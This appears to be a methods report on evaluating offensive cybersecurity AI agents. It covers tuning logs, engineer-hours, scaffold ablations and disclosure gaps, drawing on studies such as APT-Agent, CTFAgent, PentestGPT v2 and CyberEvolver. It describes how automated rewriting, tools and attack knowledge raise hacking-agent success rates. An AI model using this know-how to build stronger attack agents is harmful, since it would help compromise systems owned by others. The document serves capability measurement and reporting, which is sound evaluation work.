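In two studies from 2026, an AI system does most of the tuning. In *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent attacks a target, a model diagnoses the failure, and the system rewrites the agent's prompts, its stored attack knowledge and the code that processes tool output. It can make up to 16 attempts on each target. The researchers compared it with 16 attempts by the unchanged agent, so the improved agent had no advantage in the number of attempts allowed.

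They tested four models in each of four settings, covering CTFs, penetration tests and known or unknown software vulnerabilities. The rewritten agents had a solve rate 13.6 percentage points higher on average, with gains from 5 to 39 points, and used 17.5% fewer tokens. With Kimi-K2.5, for example, the solve rate on 200 CTFs rose from 39.6% to 54.7%.

One of the 16 attempts uses the original agent, so there are up to 15 rewritten versions per target, or up to 3,000 for the 200 CTFs. At that scale, the number of versions doesn't measure human effort. The human work went into designing the rewriting system, so a log that started with the first attack would miss it.

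*SelfOp* (Ullah, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scaffold fixed and has the agent's own model revise a set of written instructions for reproducing known software vulnerabilities. After training on fewer than 200 tasks, GPT-5.4-mini's solve rate rose from 38% to 55%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 49% to 67.5%. The test set had only 80 tasks, so each score has a standard error of more than 5 points, but gains of 17 points or more are unlikely to be chance alone. The researchers used a sample because a single run over the benchmark's 1,507 tasks costs about $3,000.

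People outside the project supplied a lot of the information used to revise the instructions, although no engineer rewrote them by hand. For each training task, the revising model could read the original bug report, a record of the crash and the developer's patch. An hours column would include almost none of this contribution. Instructions written by GPT-5.4-mini also raised GPT-5.4 from 49% to 62%, so much of the gain comes from general knowledge about the task, which another team could copy as a text file.

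Human input can also be as little as a single approval. In *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026), a person reviews the starting scaffold, and an AI system then patches it automatically.

A log of AI-written changes needs to include the system that wrote them, the information it had and the computing it used. If the tested model improved its own prompt with no outside information, an attacker with the same model and enough computing could probably repeat the gain. If a stronger model wrote the prompt, or the system read developers' patches, the attacker would also need that model or those patches. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science permits prompt tuning by a language model and asks for the same record of each iteration as for manual tuning. Software can generate much of that record automatically. *HarnessPro* (2026) lists one system designed to make an AI's edits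 to its scaffold traceable.

### Repairs, attack knowledge and fixes for one task

A log that records only hours does not distinguish two hours spent repairing a broken command line from two hours spent writing instructions for attacking a type of database. The repair removes an obstacle that the testers created, which METR would call a spurious failure. If the score then rises, the model could probably do the work all along. The instructions give the agent knowledge that the model may not have had, so any rise that follows is partly due to the person who wrote them.

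A simple test for separating the two is whether the change would also help an agent on tasks outside security. A working command line or an instruction not to stop and ask questions would help, but advice on database attacks would not. The decompiler is again a borderline case. Researchers can log it as security knowledge and describe it, so that readers who disagree can reclassify it.

A fix may also help with only one task. If the agent solves one more task after a change, and the change refers to something found only in that task, researchers should label it as task-specific in the log. Such a fix raises the development score but does nothing on held-out tasks. Fan and colleagues made task-specific fixes on purpose, because they counted every broken target as a success. They did not study whether an agent rewritten for one target does better on others, so their gains show what an attacker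 could achieve with repeated access to a target, but not how well the agent would do on its first attempt at a new one.

### Five entries from a sample log

The invented study had 12 tuning iterations. Five of its log entries might look like this:

| Date | Person's skill | Hours | Component changed | Reason | Tasks seen | Solved before and after, of 20 | Code version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
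| 2 March | Machine learning | 3 | Prompt, general guidance: nobody will answer questions | Attempts ended with requests for instructions | 14 | 6, then 8 | 4e1a09c |
| 4 March | Reverse engineering | 9 | Tools, security knowledge: added a decompiler | Model used up its budget reading machine code | 5 | 8, then 11 | b72d5f1 |
| 9 March | Machine learning | 4 | Test environment, repair: corrected a setting | Target machine crashed in three tasks | 9 | 11, then 13 | 09c3e8a |
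| 12 March | Machine learning | 6 | Prompt, general guidance: added a planning step, later removed | Agent repeated commands that had failed | 7 | 13, then 12 | d58b610 |
| 18 March | Reverse engineering | 1 | Prompt, task-specific: a hint about a file format, drafted by an AI model | Agent misread one file | 1 by the engineer, 7 by the AI model | 13, then 14 | 7fa2c94 |

The work logged in the first three entries took 16 hours and raised the score from 6 tasks to 13. The other 54 hours added one more task. An attacker could therefore have reached nearly the same development score in about a quarter of the time, which readers could not tell from the 70-hour total alone.

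The log also shows that discarding the planning step may have been a mistake. Each score comes from one run of 20 tasks and has a standard error of about two tasks, so the drop from 13 to 12 is too small to show that the step did harm. Because the log keeps the discarded version, another team can retest it.

A paper could print this summary and put the full log in an appendix:

> We started from a public plain agent (version 2.3) and spent 70 engineer-hours on tuning, 44 by a machine learning engineer and 26 by a reverse engineer. Over 12 iterations, we wrote nine prompt versions and read transcripts from 16 of the 20 development tasks. The agent solved 6 development tasks before tuning and 14 after it. Two of the additional solves came from a repair to the test environment and one from a task-specific hint that an AI model drafted. Tuning took 243 runs and 430 million tokens. We then ran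 the agent with three prompt versions on 40 held-out tasks that we had not inspected. It solved 17, 18 and 21 tasks, a mean of 46.7%.

The summary gives all three held-out results and their mean, not only the best score.

### Are hours too noisy and costly to record?

The hours spent on a prompt can't be measured exactly, because people think about a problem on the way home, divide a day between projects and fill in timesheets from memory. When two figures are close, such as 60 hours for one team and 80 for another, a reader should not conclude that the second team worked harder.

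Larger differences in hours remain clear even when the records are inaccurate. If the true values were 50% above Palisade's figure of 17 hours and 50% below its figure of 500, they would be about 25 and 250, still a tenfold difference. Estimates this rough can still distinguish an afternoon's work from a week's or a year's, which is most of what a reader needs to judge who could repeat the result. A team that distrusts its timesheets can report a range. Outsiders can't verify hours directly, but they can compare them with the dates of the code versions and runs.

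Logging takes little time if people write the entries as they go. At five minutes each, the 12 entries in the invented study would take one hour, or about 1.4% of the 70 hours. Reconstructing the entries months later would take longer and give less accurate figures.

A log can also save work during tuning. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) describes an AI system that improves scaffolds automatically. Without a record of past edits and their results, the system tended to rediscover similar fixes and waste its budget. Engineers working on the same agent could easily do the same, although the paper includes no tests with people.

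Small teams may have to choose what to record, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritize. Code versions, run counts and token use take almost no effort to record because software can store them automatically. Teams should next record the skill involved, the approximate hours and the reason for each change, since nobody can recover these from the files afterwards.

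## How is a scaffold ablation designed and read?

The result of a scaffold ablation depends on which agent the researchers start from. A component can seem useless when they remove it from a complete agent and essential when they add it to a basic one, even if neither result is due to chance.

### Removing one component, adding one, or testing every combination

Published studies use three main designs:

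- Removal: the researchers start with the finished agent and take out one component at a time. An agent with *k* components needs *k* + 1 configurations, including the complete one.
- Addition: they start with a plain agent and add components, either one at a time or stacked on top of one another. This also takes *k* + 1 configurations.
- All combinations: they test the agent with every possible subset of its components, which takes 2<sup>*k*</sup> configurations. Three components need 8, and ten need 1,024.

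For two components A and B, let *S*<sub>AB</sub> be the score with both, *S*<sub>A</sub> and *S*<sub>B</sub> the scores with only one, and *S*<sub>0</sub> the score with neither. The two simpler designs measure the value of A differently:

Removal: *S*<sub>AB</sub> − *S*<sub>B</sub>

Addition: *S*<sub>A</sub> − *S*<sub>0</sub>

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the interaction:

*I* = *S*<sub>AB</sub> − *S*<sub>A</sub> − *S*<sub>B</sub> + *S*<sub>0</sub>

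If *I* is zero, the components contribute independently and both designs give the same result. If *I* is negative, the components overlap, so each can partly substitute for the other. If *I* is positive, at least one of them works better when the other is present.

The invented study from the first section shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose its agent, which solves 21 of 40 held-out tasks, has both a decompiler and a disassembler, which lists a program's machine instructions. Or suppose it has a decompiler and a line in the prompt that explains when to use it. The scores might look like this:

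| Configuration | Decompiler and disassembler | Decompiler and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 21 | 21 |
| Decompiler only | 20 | 14 |
| Other component only | 20 | 14 |
| Neither | 13 | 14 |

In the example with overlapping tools, the agent solves eight fewer tasks when both tools are removed but only one fewer when either is removed alone, so a reader who saw only the single removals might conclude that the agent needs neither. In the example with the instruction, removing either component loses seven tasks, and adding either one alone to the plain agent gains none. The two components together contribute seven tasks, but a reader who added up the separate losses would credit them with 14.

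A removal study can detect this with one extra configuration, the agent with both components removed. The components overlap if removing both reduces performance by more than the sum of the separate losses, and they depend on each other if it reduces performance by less.

To give each component a single number, researchers can average its effect over every order in which the components could be added. These averages, called Shapley values, add up to the joint gain. The overlapping tools get four tasks each, and the dependent pair get three and a half each. Shapley values don't show how the components interact, so a reader still needs the four scores.

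### APT-Agent and its four configurations

Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *APT-Agent*, tested all four combinations of two modules. Their agent runs GPT-4o against a practice machine with deliberate vulnerabilities and tries to retrieve a file from it. One module, the rectifier, corrects the model when it invents the name of an attack module. It compares the name with a database of 3,253 valid ones and substitutes the closest match. The other is a memory that lists the commands already tried and whether each succeeded. The team attacked seven services on the machine, with ten runs each, for a total of 70 runs per configuration:

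| Configuration | Successful runs, of 70 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both modules | 59 | 84.3% |
| Memory only | 50 | 71.4% |
| Rectifier only | 46 | 65.7% |
| Neither | 38 | 54.3% |

Removing the rectifier lowers the number of successful runs by 9, and removing the memory lowers it by 13. Removing both lowers it by 21, close to the sum of 22. The interaction is 59 − 50 − 46 + 38 = 1 run, so the effects nearly add. The addition design gives almost the same values, 8 runs for the rectifier and 12 for the memory. Nearly additive effects make sense here because the rectifier repairs names and the memory prevents repetition, so neither module can substitute for the other.

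Chance could still account for the rectifier's 9 runs. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between 59 and 50 successes out of 70 is

√(0.843 × 0.157 / 70 + 0.714 × 0.286 / 70) ≈ 0.069

The difference is 12.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either side) from −0.7 to 26.4 points. The rectifier probably helps, but the interval just includes zero, so the scores alone don't rule out that it does nothing. For the memory, the same calculation gives an interval from 4.6 to 32.6 points, which excludes zero.

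The interaction is much less certain than either effect because it combines the noise of four scores. Its 95% interval is about 1 ± 15 runs. The modules could therefore overlap or depend on each other considerably and this experiment might not detect it, so "nearly additive" describes only the best estimate.

These intervals show how much the results might change if the team repeated the experiment on the same seven services. They don't cover other targets, where the model might invent names more or less often.

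Records from the runs provide evidence that success rates can't. Across the ablation runs, the model invented 16 of the 53 attack-module names it used, and the rectifier corrected 10 of those. The rectifier therefore worked as intended, although correcting a name doesn't guarantee that the run succeeded.

With both modules removed, APT-Agent still has components for choosing the next stage of the attack, writing commands and summarising results, as well as code that fills in missing settings. The 21 runs measure what the two modules add to the rest of this scaffold. The remaining 38 successes came from the model and that scaffold together, so 54.3% is not the model's own score.

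Li and colleagues also replaced the memory with standard alternatives, which tests whether their design beats the obvious substitutes, whereas removing the memory tests whether the agent needs one at all. The agent succeeded in five out of five runs with their memory, two with the full conversation history, and one with periodic summaries. Five runs are too few to be confident that five successes and two reflect a real difference, but the share of repeated commands supports the same ranking, at 17% with their memory, 40% with the full history and 69% with summaries.

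### Overlapping modules in CTFAgent

In another study, the losses from removing each component separately add up to much less than the loss from removing both. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, built an agent called CTFAgent with two additions. A retrieval module looks up security knowledge relevant to the task. An environment module gives the model interactive command lines and better CTF tools, an approach already explored in 2024 with the academic agent EnIGMA.

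CTFAgent solved 73 of 100 tasks from InterCode-CTF. It solved 14 fewer without retrieval and 12 fewer without the environment module, which adds up to 26. The baseline solved 39, which is 34 fewer than the full agent. If the baseline lacks only these two modules, removing retrieval from the full agent loses 14 tasks, while adding it to the baseline gains 22.

The two modules could plausibly overlap, because a model that has looked up how to exploit a weakness may need only a basic command line, and a model with good tools may work out the exploit by trial and error. But the interaction of −8 tasks has a 95% interval of roughly ±19 tasks if the results are independent, and the baseline may differ from CTFAgent in other ways. The example is therefore better evidence that the two designs can give different values than that the modules overlap.

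### Components added in a stack

Many security papers use the word "ablation" for a series of additions. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) starts with the agent PentestGPT, adds a running summary, then replaces the free-form plan with a structured to-do list, and finally adds retrieval from a hacking handbook. Each version keeps the earlier changes, and each was tested on two machines. *Pen-Strategist* (2026) makes a similar comparison on three machines, first giving an existing agent a model trained to form strategies and then adding a model that predicts the next step. The step-prediction model was never tested alone, so its measured value applies only to an agent that already has the strategy model.

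Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, built up their agent, PentestGPT v2, in the same way. The base agent had a command line, a simple prompt and a history that dropped the oldest messages. They added three components in turn:

- a tool layer with structured interfaces to 38 security tools, documentation and ready-made sequences of actions
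- a planner that estimates how difficult each line of attack is and abandons unpromising ones
- a memory that stores discovered facts outside the conversation

Each version was tested with GPT-5.2 on three benchmarks. XBOW has 104 short web security tasks, the PentestGPT benchmark has 13 machines that require a complete attack, and GOAD simulates a company network with five machines.

| Configuration | XBOW | PentestGPT benchmark, of 13 | GOAD, of 5 |
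|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With tool layer and planner | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With all three | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tool layer raises the XBOW score by 14 points but does not change the GOAD score. Deng and colleagues conclude that short tasks mostly need better tools, while attacks across several machines need better planning. They found a similar pattern in 200 failed runs by earlier agents, attributing 68% of failures on XBOW to missing tools or knowledge and 79% of those on GOAD to poor planning or lost information.

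The tools may still matter on GOAD despite the unchanged score, because the planner may have gained its extra machine only with the tool layer already in place. To check, the team would have to remove the tool layer from the finished agent. If the GOAD score then fell from 4 machines to 2, the finished agent would need the tools there, even though adding them first made no difference. GOAD has only five machines, so the smallest improvement it can measure is 20 points.

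The order in which components are added also affects how much of the gain the table attributes to the planner and how much to the memory. The planner uses an estimate of how full the model's context is, and the memory helps to calculate that estimate. The final 8 points on XBOW, which come from adding the memory, may therefore include gains from the planner working better. Adding the memory before the planner could produce a different split. The text describes variants "with individual components disabled", which would be a removal design, but the table adds the components cumulatively.

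Cost probably didn't keep Deng and colleagues from testing the other four combinations. At the median costs they report for the finished agent, one pass through all three benchmarks comes to about $100. Three passes with each of the four would have cost around $1,200, less than half of the $2,760 they estimate for their main comparison.

The finished agent's 85% on XBOW is the best of three trials, and its mean was 83%. Taking the best of several runs inflates a score, but the differences between rows remain roughly right if the team scored every row the same way.

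### Procedural documentation over 180 runs

Documentation is easy to ablate because researchers can remove text without breaking any code. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) re-analyses an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 CTF challenges three times with each of four amounts of written guidance, for 180 runs in total. The model and tools stayed the same.

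| Guidance | Length in tokens | Successful runs, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions only | 591 | 35 |
| Lessons from earlier attempts | 12,865 | 37 |
| Attack templates | 17,253 | 38 |
| Lessons, templates and an index | 36,001 | 39 |

The success rate rises with every step, from 77.8% to 86.7%, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the total gain of 8.9 points runs from −6.8 to 24.6, which includes both zero and 16.2 points, the average gain from similar guidance on a benchmark covering 11 other fields. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a benefit of typical size. Detecting a true gain of 8.9 points four times out of five would require about 290 runs per condition, over six times as many as this study had.

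The four conditions come close to testing the lessons and the templates both separately and together. Adding the lessons produces two more successful runs when the agent has only tool definitions, and one more when it already has the templates. That difference means nothing with numbers this small, and the longest version also contains navigation files that neither shorter version has. But readers can still look for overlap between the benefits of the lessons and the templates, which they couldn't do from comparing only the shortest and longest versions.

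Chacko and colleagues suggest that good tools can replace documentation, so the two may overlap in the sense used above. The tools in this experiment checked each command's format and returned structured results within seconds, so the model could learn from its mistakes as it worked. Chacko and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent may have had little room to improve, because it already succeeded in more than three quarters of its runs without guidance.

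Deng and colleagues found a larger effect when they gave the original PentestGPT the tool documentation it had lacked. Its XBOW score rose from 27% to 38%. That agent had a much lower starting score and its tools did not return structured results, so either difference could explain the larger effect. To separate these explanations, Chacko and colleagues propose testing each level of guidance with both structured tools and a raw command line, on tasks hard enough to leave room for improvement.

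More guidance can also hurt performance. On one challenge, the agent succeeded in two of three runs with the templates and in one of three with everything. The researchers trace the failures to a lesson from earlier attempts that steered the model towards an unsuitable technique. Three runs per setup are too few to establish an effect, but the transcripts show how extra text could lower a score.

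### Tools that the agent could still reach

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an exercise in which members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science removed tools from the scaffold of two openly released models. The models attempted 40 tasks from Cybench and 79 from InterCode-CTF, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The scaffold had one tool for running Python code and others for the Bash command line. The testers removed the Python tool in one variation and the Bash tools in another, and held everything else constant.

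Success rates fell slightly, but the effect was not significant in the statistical model. The testers had removed the tools from the scaffold but left both programs installed on the machine, and the transcripts show that the agents found another way to use them. A model without the Python tool could start Python from the command line, and a model without Bash could run commands from a Python script. The experiment measured the value of convenient access to each program, so it doesn't show whether hacking agents need the programs themselves.

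The prompts worked in the opposite direction, because they still listed the missing tools as available and the models sometimes tried to call them. The testers deliberately kept the tools in the prompts to see how well the agents would cope, but this adds a handicap separate from the loss of the tools. An ordinary ablation would avoid it by also updating the prompt.

Removing a tool raised token use, even where the score barely changed. On InterCode-CTF, removing Python reportedly increased token use 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. The exact multiples are doubtful because they imply far lower token use in ordinary runs than the exercise reports elsewhere. Still, an agent that needs many more tokens to reach the same score would do worse under a tighter token limit, so how useful a tool appears depends partly on that limit.

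Seah and colleagues recommend stronger interventions in future, such as uninstalling Python or preventing Python scripts from running Bash commands. A team needs to say whether it hid a component from the model, disabled it or deleted it, because "without Python" could describe any of the three.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair ablation needs equal budgets, enough repeated runs, held-out tasks and a chance to adapt the reduced agent.

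Two configurations can have different budgets in practice even when their settings look identical. A step limit favours components that do a lot of work in each step, while a token limit also counts the text a component adds. The longest documentation in Chacko and colleagues' experiment takes up 36,001 tokens before the agent does anything. Under an equal token limit, the agent without documentation could use those tokens on the task. Either limit is reasonable if the team states which one it chose and records what each configuration used.

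Li and colleagues set a limit of 30 iterations per stage, but report that the last stage of the attack on one service took 52 iterations on average without the memory. Either the figure counts something else or the agent without the memory had a larger budget than the full agent. If its budget was larger, it had extra chances to succeed, and the ablation understates the memory's value.

The number of runs should depend on the smallest effect the team wants to detect. If the rectifier in APT-Agent really adds 12.9 points, about 160 runs per configuration would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Li and colleagues made 70. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many runs. Running both configurations on the same tasks also reduces noise, because the difficulty of the tasks affects both scores alike. The team can then count the tasks that only one configuration solves.

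A component, like a prompt, needs testing on held-out tasks. Deng and colleagues chose the weights in their planner using 30 recorded runs on machines outside the PentestGPT benchmark. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* tuned its prompts on one machine and ran the comparison on two others. Li and colleagues aimed their rectifier at the stage where early runs had produced the most invented names. If those runs attacked the same seven services as the ablation, the ablation shows how well the rectifier solves a problem its designers had already seen, and the gain might be smaller on a new target.

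### A reduced agent with the wrong prompts

Researchers tune a scaffold's parts to work together. When they remove one, the remaining prompts may refer to a tool that no longer exists or expect information that no longer arrives. The score then falls for two reasons. Let *F* be the finished agent's score, *R* the score just after the removal, and *R\** the score after the team has adapted the remaining parts. The measured loss is

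*F* − *R* = (*F* − *R\**) + (*R\** − *R*)

The first term on the right is the performance the agent loses even after the team has adapted it to work without the component. The second is the loss from the mismatch, which a few changes to the prompt might repair. A team that doesn't retune the agent measures the sum of the two and attributes all of it to the component.

The ablation in *PentestGPT* (2023) shows how large the second term can be. The original PentestGPT uses three modules to guide a human tester. A reasoning module maintains a tree of tasks, a generation module turns each task into detailed instructions, and a parsing module condenses the output of security tools. The researchers switched off one module at a time, using GPT-4 throughout.

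Without the reasoning module, PentestGPT completed only 53.6% as many sub-tasks as the full version. This reduced agent also did worse than GPT-4 with no PentestGPT modules, so something left in the scaffold must have been doing harm, and the drop can't all be attributed to losing the reasoning module. The researchers attribute the harm to the generation module, whose additional sub-tasks cluttered the model's context, and to prompts that no longer matched the reduced agent. In the thesis *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025), one of PentestGPT's developers, says that nobody had tailored the prompts to this variant.

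A team allowed to adapt the reduced agent could have switched off the generation module too and returned to roughly the plain GPT-4 score. The ablated module's value is therefore at most the gap between the full version and plain GPT-4, which is smaller than the loss in the ablation. It could be smaller still, because better prompts might have lifted the reduced agent above plain GPT-4.

In the same ablation, removing the parsing module caused only a slight drop in performance, a sign that its function overlaps with other parts of the system. The researchers explain that GPT-4's context could hold most of the raw output and that the reasoning module kept the information the agent needed. The loss from removing parsing might have been larger if the reasoning module had also been removed, or if the model had a shorter context.

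In the invented study, suppose the agent solves 14 held-out tasks after the researchers remove the decompiler. The transcripts show that it keeps calling the missing tool because a sentence in the prompt still recommends it. The researchers delete that sentence and adjust the advice on compiled programs, using only the development tasks, and the agent then solves 17 held-out tasks. The decompiler's apparent value falls from seven tasks to four, because the outdated prompt accounted for three of the seven.

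Retuning every reduced agent as thoroughly as the finished one would multiply the work, and few teams could do it, but a smaller effort removes the worst of the problem. The team can correct every reference to the missing component, read some failed transcripts and allow each reduced agent the same small number of tuning iterations. This removes failures that the ablation itself created, which are spurious failures in METR's terms. The rules should forbid adding another component that does the same job, since the experiment would then compare two components. Publishing the scores before and after these changes lets readers see how much the changes mattered.

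Some engineers may want to measure an unadapted agent, since nobody will rewrite the prompt if a tool fails during a real attack. This is a legitimate test of robustness, and the joint exercise came close to it by leaving the missing tools in the prompt. But it doesn't measure how well the model would do in a scaffold designed without the tool, which readers need to know to judge how much of the score is due to the model.

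### Software components and the hours behind them

An ablation measures how much a scaffold component adds to the score, not how much work it took to create. The tool layer in PentestGPT v2 added 14 points on XBOW, and the ablation table would be the same whether its interfaces to 38 tools had taken two weeks or six months to build. In the sample log from the invented study, the decompiler took nine hours of work, and the instruction telling the agent that nobody would answer its questions took three. Removing either one might reduce the number of tasks solved by the same amount.

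Much of the effort also leaves no component in the finished agent for an ablation to remove. The engineer in the sample log spent six hours on a planning step and then discarded it. The hours people spent reading transcripts to find out which changes were worth making left no component either.

Other human help remains in every configuration. Where a service in the APT-Agent experiment required guessing a password, Li and colleagues supplied a short list that included the correct one, to limit the length of the runs and focus on the agent's reasoning. All four configurations had the list, so subtracting one score from another cancels out its contribution. The ablation can't show how many of the 38 successes without either module depended on the list.

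A team can measure how the score changes with engineer-hours by testing dated versions of the whole agent. In the invented study, the team could run the versions saved after 3, 16 and 70 engineer-hours on the same held-out tasks with the same token budget. All three runs would need the repaired test machine, since otherwise the earliest version would fail tasks because of crashes unrelated to the agent. If the versions solved 13, 19 and 21 tasks, the last 54 hours would have added two tasks.

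The resulting curve describes how one team reached its final agent, and engineers with other skills would produce a different curve. It also doesn't show which component produced a gain when several changed between two saved versions. A team needs both the ablation and the log of hours to learn what the components contribute and how many hours they took to build.

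## What do published offensive studies disclose, and what do they withhold?

Researchers who publish a hacking agent usually explain how it works, how many times they ran it and what happened when they removed a component. They report far less about the work that went into developing it. None of the three agent papers compared below gives engineer-hours or a count of tuning iterations in its main text. Some teams also withhold prompts and code to keep them from attackers, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of hours.

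### Seven records in three agent papers

In *Shell or Nothing*, Mai, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced TermiAgent, which starts with only a range of network addresses and tries to take control of a machine. They tested it on realistic targets they had built and on Auto-Pen-Bench, an existing set of 33 CTF tasks. The table compares their paper with those on CTFAgent and APT-Agent, two agents whose ablations appear in the previous section. "Not stated" means the information is in neither the paper nor its appendices, and "Not in main text" means it is missing from the main text but may be in an appendix.

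| Record | TermiAgent, Mai and colleagues | CTFAgent, Ji and colleagues | APT-Agent, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer-hours | Not stated | Not in main text | Not in main text |
| Tuning iterations | Not stated | Not in main text | Not in main text |
| Prompts | About 700 lines, not printed | Some in an appendix | Not in main text, but the paper says the code is on GitHub |
| Separate tuning tasks | Not stated | Not in main text | None described in main text for the whole agent |
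| Plain-agent baseline | On CTF tasks only | Each benchmark's own basic agent | Two earlier systems instead |
| Component ablations | Two modules, one at a time | Two modules, one at a time | Two modules, separately and together |
| Runs per condition | Five per target, and one success is enough | One per task | Ten per service, 70 in total |

These three papers are not a representative sample. All three come from academic research and include ablations, so they may disclose more than the average study, and they don't support conclusions about tests by companies or governments. They show that a team can report ablations of its agent without reporting how much work went into the agent.

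All three papers mention human work without measuring it. Two penetration-testing experts guided Mai and colleagues' analysis of public attack code, but the paper doesn't say how long this took or what the agent cost to build. It reports running costs much more precisely. Across 18 realistic targets that both TermiAgent and a rival agent had broken into, TermiAgent's cheapest successful attempt per target cost $0.0074 on average.

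Ji and colleagues collected common problems the model had with its tools and wrote hints for them by hand. One hint reads, "Don't rush to analyze, try looking at the decompiled results." The hints are all in one file, so the team could easily have counted them. Li and colleagues say they found a good format for the agent's memory through experimentation, but they don't state in the main text how many formats of their own they tried. They do report that they dropped GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama3-7B because neither ever completed an attack.

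Studies discussed earlier supply some of the missing records. Petrov and Volkov report engineer-hours for two agents, Wei and colleagues separate development tasks from test tasks, and Deng and colleagues include a plain base agent.

### A plain agent that beat a complex one

The results for TermiAgent show why a plain-agent baseline matters. Auto-Pen-Bench comes with its own agent, which has essential tools and a short general prompt. Mai and colleagues ran both agents with the same four models, allowing five attempts per task:

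| Model | TermiAgent, of 33 | Built-in agent, of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B | 15 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 5 |

TermiAgent did better with three of the models, but with GPT-5 the built-in agent solved twice as many tasks, and its score of 22 is the highest in the table. Mai and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 had seen the benchmark's official solutions, which used the built-in agent, because its training data ends on 30 September 2024, close to the benchmark's release. The paper introducing the benchmark dates from October 2024, so this explanation works only if the solutions were online by the end of September.

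TermiAgent's scaffold may also be a poor fit for GPT-5. On 230 of the realistic targets, TermiAgent succeeded on 91 with GPT-5 and 131 with Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. Memorised CTF solutions can't explain that difference. Testing a plain agent on the same targets would have helped to show whether the scaffold lowered GPT-5's success rate, but Mai and colleagues left the plain agent out because its design was closely tied to the CTF tasks.

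On the realistic targets, TermiAgent is therefore compared with only two rivals, VulnBot and an automated version of PentestGPT. PentestGPT succeeded on none of the 230 targets. In more than half of its attempts, it issued a scanning command with a placeholder instead of the target's address, which is a spurious failure in METR's terms. With GPT-5, VulnBot succeeded on 3 targets, and its execution module often couldn't handle the model's long commands. Mai and colleagues kept PentestGPT's original prompts, which keeps the comparison faithful to the published system but leaves in faults that its developers would probably have fixed. Some of TermiAgent's lead may come from this difference in tuning, but a reader can't tell how much without knowing the hours spent on each agent.

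Li and colleagues also used PentestGPT as a baseline, although its developers designed it to advise a human tester. In their tests, a person could copy commands and enter simple prompts that followed PentestGPT's own feedback, and a run counted as a failure if it needed more than three interventions. PentestGPT succeeded in 13 of 70 runs. The other baseline, a chain of prompts called Script Kiddie, succeeded in 34. In the ablation, APT-Agent without its two new modules succeeded in 38, four more than Script Kiddie. The full agent led Script Kiddie by 25 runs, so most of that lead appeared only when the modules were present.

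Task instructions can also contain human help. Some Auto-Pen-Bench instructions give the agent login details or tell it which program to start. When Mai and colleagues reduced the instructions to the network range and the goal, TermiAgent's score fell from 15 tasks to 8 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 15 to 10 with Qwen3-30B. Nearly half of the tasks solved with DeepSeek-V3 had therefore depended on information from the benchmark's designers. Mai and colleagues print one original instruction and its shortened version in an appendix.

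### Results that readers can check

Raw counts let readers check a paper's claims even without the code. Mai and colleagues write that TermiAgent succeeded on more than half of the realistic targets with every model, but their results table includes a count of 91 out of 230, which is 40%.

The scoring rule also leaves the success rate for a single attempt unclear. With Qwen3-30B, TermiAgent succeeded at least once in five attempts on 118 of the 230 targets (51%). Between 118 and 590 of the 1,150 attempts therefore succeeded, so the rate for a single attempt could be anywhere from 10% to 51%. Publishing the number of successful attempts for each target would give the exact rate without revealing anything about the attacks.

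The paper on APT-Agent contains a smaller discrepancy. The team tested four methods for correcting invented names of attack modules on 78 names that the paper describes as held out. The best method reportedly corrected 51.95% of them, which matches 40 out of 77 but no whole number out of 78, so one name may have been left out of the calculation. The team also used these names to select the best method, so its score may be slightly too high.

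Ji and colleagues allowed CTFAgent 30 rounds of interaction per task, but the main text of their paper doesn't say whether the baseline had the same limit. On InterCode-CTF, the baseline solved nothing after its fourth round, while CTFAgent solved some tasks after more than 20. If the baseline's limit was lower, part of CTFAgent's lead could have come from its larger budget. For the other benchmark, the NYU CTF Dataset, Ji and colleagues copied the baseline's scores from an earlier paper, so any difference in settings between the two papers also affects the comparison.

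CTFAgent's design drew on failure logs from both of these benchmarks, so its result in picoCTF 2024, held in May 2024, may be better evidence of how it does on new tasks. It scored 1,875 points, which put it in the top 23.6% of nearly 7,000 participants, while the scaffold from the NYU benchmark scored 925. This is a fair test only if the team had finished tuning before it saw the challenges. The agent can also look up knowledge taken from 1,084 published solutions to earlier CTF challenges, so a reader needs to know whether any of them solve a test task. Readers could check both points with a dated tuning log and a list of those solutions.

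### What wider audits found

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how often researchers report the settings they used to test language models. They searched OpenAlex, a database of academic work, for papers published from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. Of these, 18,574 tested a named model on a practical task and gave a numerical result. DeepSeek V4 Flash extracted the information from each paper, and two people coded a sample to check the model's more subjective judgements.

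The team could obtain readable full text for 4,766 papers. The table shows how many of them disclosed each setting, counting only papers to which the setting applied:

| Setting | Papers that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Tool use | 5.6% |
| All applicable configuration settings | 1.2% |

The last figure is 36 of 3,052 papers. The share rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% for 2026, so reporting may be improving from a very low level.

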